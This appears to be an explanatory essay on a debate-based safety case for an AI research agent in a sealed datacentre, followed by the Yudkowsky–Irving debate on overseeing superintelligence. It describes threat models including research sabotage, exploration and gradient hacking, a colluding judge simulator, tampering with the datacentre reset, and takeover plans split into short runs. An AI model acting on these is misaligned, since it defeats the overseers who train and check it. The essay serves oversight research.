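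A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Earlier sketches of safety cases for AI relied mainly on test results, while the debate sketch relies on the theory of how debate rewards a model. Much of the debate sketch is hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case with current techniques.

### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

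The setting is an AI company that uses its own model for AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses research plans with staff but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

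The worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or designing a misleading experiment. The sketch leaves out questions of value and assumes that the agent is only slightly better than people. It makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
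3. The error rate stays low once the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In a shorter summary, UK AISI describes the first two claims as a route to outer alignment, which means rewarding the right behaviour. The other two deal with inner alignment, the problem that a model may learn something other than what its rewards were meant to teach. Continued training is supposed to solve this well enough for settings where a few mistakes are acceptable.

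### How much stronger the second debater may have to be

The first claim requires a pair of models that are in equilibrium and small enough to run. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, where Bob's job is harder than Alice's, so they require that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. They want a proof of this for whatever protocol the developer uses.

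That requirement is weak. If the factor were the square of the question's length, Bob could need 100 million times Alice's computing power for a 10,000-word question and still meet it. The sketch's definitions give a stricter example, "Bob requires only slightly more compute than Alice", which is closer to what a developer could pay for. The bound proved so far for prover-estimator debate allows Bob to need much more compute than that.

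If developers can't train a Bob as strong as the proof assumes, they will train a weaker one. The equilibrium in the theorem still exists, but Alice's best policy against the weaker Bob may be to lie.

### A flat learning curve

Training changes a model in small steps, so at best it finds a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either debater. Developers can look for signs of this, such as rewards that have stopped rising and outputs that look reasonable. But flat results can also occur when training fails. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed flat and it never learned the task.

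It is harder to show that a local equilibrium is also a global one. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that training could find a global equilibrium in reasonable time. For games small enough to write out as a table, an algorithm can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in linear time. This evidence seems even weaker than they suggest, because the time is linear in the size of the table, and a table for 500-bit statements would have 2⁵⁰⁰ rows. Buhl and colleagues also expect debate to be slow to train, since a model may have to turn what it knows from experience into very large argument trees.

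A sufficiently capable model might also interfere with its own training by exploiting knowledge of how its outputs will change its weights, which is called gradient hacking. The sketch sets this risk aside by assuming the agent isn't capable enough, but that assumption becomes less safe as models get stronger.

### Good moves that the debaters never try

Buhl and colleagues think the most likely obstacle is exploration hacking, where a model avoids a move that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Bob might know an argument that exposes faked data, for example, and never use it. The same model plays both sides, so no other debater would use it either.

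Training can reward only the moves that debaters make during training. If Bob makes the argument once in a million debates and training runs for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never comes up. Rewards still level off as usual, and the outputs look fine. Giving both debaters more computing power doesn't help, because Bob already knows the argument.

The sketch therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get them yet. Among the ideas that Buhl and colleagues list are:

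- Draw many samples from a weaker model that developers trust. If one sample in 1,000 contains a good rebuttal, 5,000 samples will include it more than 99% of the time, and developers can ask why the stronger debater never uses it. The test can't reveal rebuttals that the weaker model would never find.
- Freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that neither was holding back. But a Bob with too little computing power would produce the same reassuring result.
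- Look inside the network for signs that certain extra training data would change its rewards a lot.

Buhl and colleagues prefer working on this problem to detecting scheming directly, because "is the model missing out on reward?" is a clearer question than "is the model scheming?". That seems right as long as the rewards are accurate, but if the judge rewards false answers, a model that explores better will find more of them.

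### The expensive procedure that debate stands in for

The second claim is about truth, which developers can't check directly. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every final claim. For the nine-study tree, *M* would need 6,561 human answers. Developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and that *M*'s answers are mostly true even after small disturbances.

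Obfuscated arguments could undermine the first part, because debaters with limited computing power might miss a hidden flaw that *M* would find by checking everything. The extra condition about disturbances is the stability requirement of prover-estimator debate, and the sketch includes no evidence that ordinary research questions meet it.

*M* can also be wrong by itself. Some truths may have no argument that a person could follow step by step, which Buhl and colleagues think is especially likely for research taste. Alice might also switch between two meanings of a word, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg", and judges who see only the final claims wouldn't notice. Cross-examination penalizes this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

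The judge is also a problem, because the sketch uses a model that simulates human judgement. A weak simulator would predict people's judgements badly, while a strong one might misreport them on purpose, possibly in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the simulator is capable of this, but they leave open whether the test will work for judges good enough to be useful.

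### Debates that continue after deployment

A model can behave well in training and differently afterwards, either because the work is new to it or because it was only pretending. The sketch addresses this by never stopping training. The developer runs a debate on every answer and action, and updates the model after every *k* decisions.

Let *L* be the most that one decision can cost and *T* the number of decisions. With perfect rewards, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order *Lk*√*T*. If the agent is still wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases after training, the bound becomes

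O(*Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*).

Suppose *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Leaving out constants, each term is 10,000*L* after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is 100,000*L* and the second is 1,000,000*L*. Frequent retraining therefore limits the damage from changes in behaviour, but errors that the debates miss keep adding up.

Bob's computing power is now also a running cost. If he needs 100 times as much as Alice, oversight may cost around 100 times as much as the research for as long as the agent is in use. A developer could save money by using a weaker Bob, who misses more errors, or by updating less often, which raises the first term in proportion.

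The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and staff use it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false paper half the time, ten debates would let through about one false paper in 1,000. But repeating the debate doesn't help if all ten miss a false paper for the same reason. So far, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues have found little or no benefit from using debate instead of a single AI judge to spot sabotaged research (*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, 2026).

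### How many bad actions sabotage takes

The fourth claim is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. As a worst case, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as a deliberate move by a hostile agent. They then ask whether the agent can make enough of these moves in one run to sabotage the research.

A low average error rate doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose each run takes 1,000 actions, effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and the agent errs 1% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly, each run has 10, which is too few for sabotage. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also has an error rate of 1%. Retraining won't stop this behavior if the debates fail to catch those errors.

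Buhl and colleagues recognise that the argument works only if runs can't coordinate, which is why the company resets the datacentre between runs. They note that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies of one model might coordinate without contact, since each can work out what the others would do.

Short runs may also protect less than they seem to because a long plan can be split into short steps. In an interview Reed recorded in June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving rejected the argument that models trained on tasks of a week or a month won't learn to pursue takeovers that last years. Each step of a multi-year plan can take less than a week, including writing the plan. The same reasoning applies to 12-hour runs if the papers they produce influence what the company does next.

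Continued training may make the agent stronger, and a stronger agent also needs fewer actions to do the same damage. The initial safety margin can therefore shrink even if the error rate stays the same. The oracle needs its own safety case because it can cause harm only through persuasion. That limit is less reassuring given Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters.

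### Errors that more debate can't average away

Errors that all judges share are a separate threat to the safety case. Running more debates doesn't remove them, and training then teaches the agent to give the wrong answer.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where developers can check judges' answers. But people may make different mistakes in fields where developers can't check the answers, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Earlier successes may also be misleading. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a study that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work, they found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

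Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect the problem to be worse when AI agents do alignment research than when people do:

- Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the ones that remain are those reviewers tend to miss.
- The agents' mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, which are the kind reviewers know how to look for.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate.
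- Agents that share weights, data and training methods may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

None of this requires the agent to have bad intentions, and more computing power probably makes the first problem worse.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving and Benjamin Hilton proposed a partial remedy that lets Bob overwrite a small fraction ε of the human answers. The safety case could then assume that human judgement is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, which is easier to believe than that it is always right. But developers would still have to justify their choice of ε, and an honest Bob would have to know where people go wrong. If Alice understands human error better than he does, he may choose badly which answers to overwrite.

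### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes condition probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the prospects for overseeing such systems. Yudkowsky has long warned that these systems could kill everyone. Irving had by then left AISI to become chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence.

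In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky and Irving began by listing beliefs the other might reject and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. The first belief Yudkowsky listed was that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky had set out the underlying case a year earlier, with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, in *The Problem* (2025). They argue that AI won't stop at human level and may pass through it quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, so they expect human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's. Applied to debate, their argument implies that there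 may be only a short period when agents are useful for research but still weak enough for people to check.

Irving accepts much of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted a "phase shift" as models pass human level, and said that all of today's data comes from before that shift. As an example of training that failed to carry over, he described Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. It had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it would write horribly racist poems.

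Irving also said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that oversight of this kind works for superintelligence. Models that argue back and forth lose accuracy after a couple of turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours, so current experiments aren't testing the kind of debate that would matter. The 2025 sketch expressed optimism that prover-estimator debate would avoid obfuscated arguments, but a year later Irving said there was no good solution.

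Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about what follows from this. He thinks the AI companies' mix of methods could work, although nobody has a strong argument that it will. His best argument against despair is that researchers can study some obstacles before superintelligence exists. They can mathematically describe a model with superhuman rules of thumb, prove which debate protocols fail for it, and design small experiments that reproduce the failure. For example, experiments with people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists could then describe it exactly.

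The weakness of this reply is that such work covers only the obstacles somebody has thought of. Bensinger and colleagues consider it lethally dangerous to build a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and if they are right, overlooking one obstacle could be lethal. They want governments to respond aggressively instead of relying on better alignment methods. Resolution concedes that all of its research bets could fail. It argues that any success would give people more confidence before they train a superintelligence, and it doesn't expect the companies' own experiments to provide that confidence. Irving also wants AI development to slow down now, so he isn't counting on the research being finished in time at the current pace.

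Yudkowsky's pessimism is well supported for today's methods, since Irving agrees that none of them has a proof, but less so as a claim about what institutions could achieve. Doubly-efficient debate shows that, under some conditions, a weak judge can reach the right answer even when a much stronger debater lies, and nobody has shown that useful versions of those conditions can't be met.

Buhl and colleagues' main hope for stronger systems is to use early agents, in settings where mistakes are tolerable, to do the alignment research that later systems will need. But Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, expect human judgement of this kind of research to be systematically flawed. They warn that the research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if no agent attempts sabotage. Each run of the agent might then be low-stakes, even though people would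 use its papers to decide whether to deploy a superintelligence.
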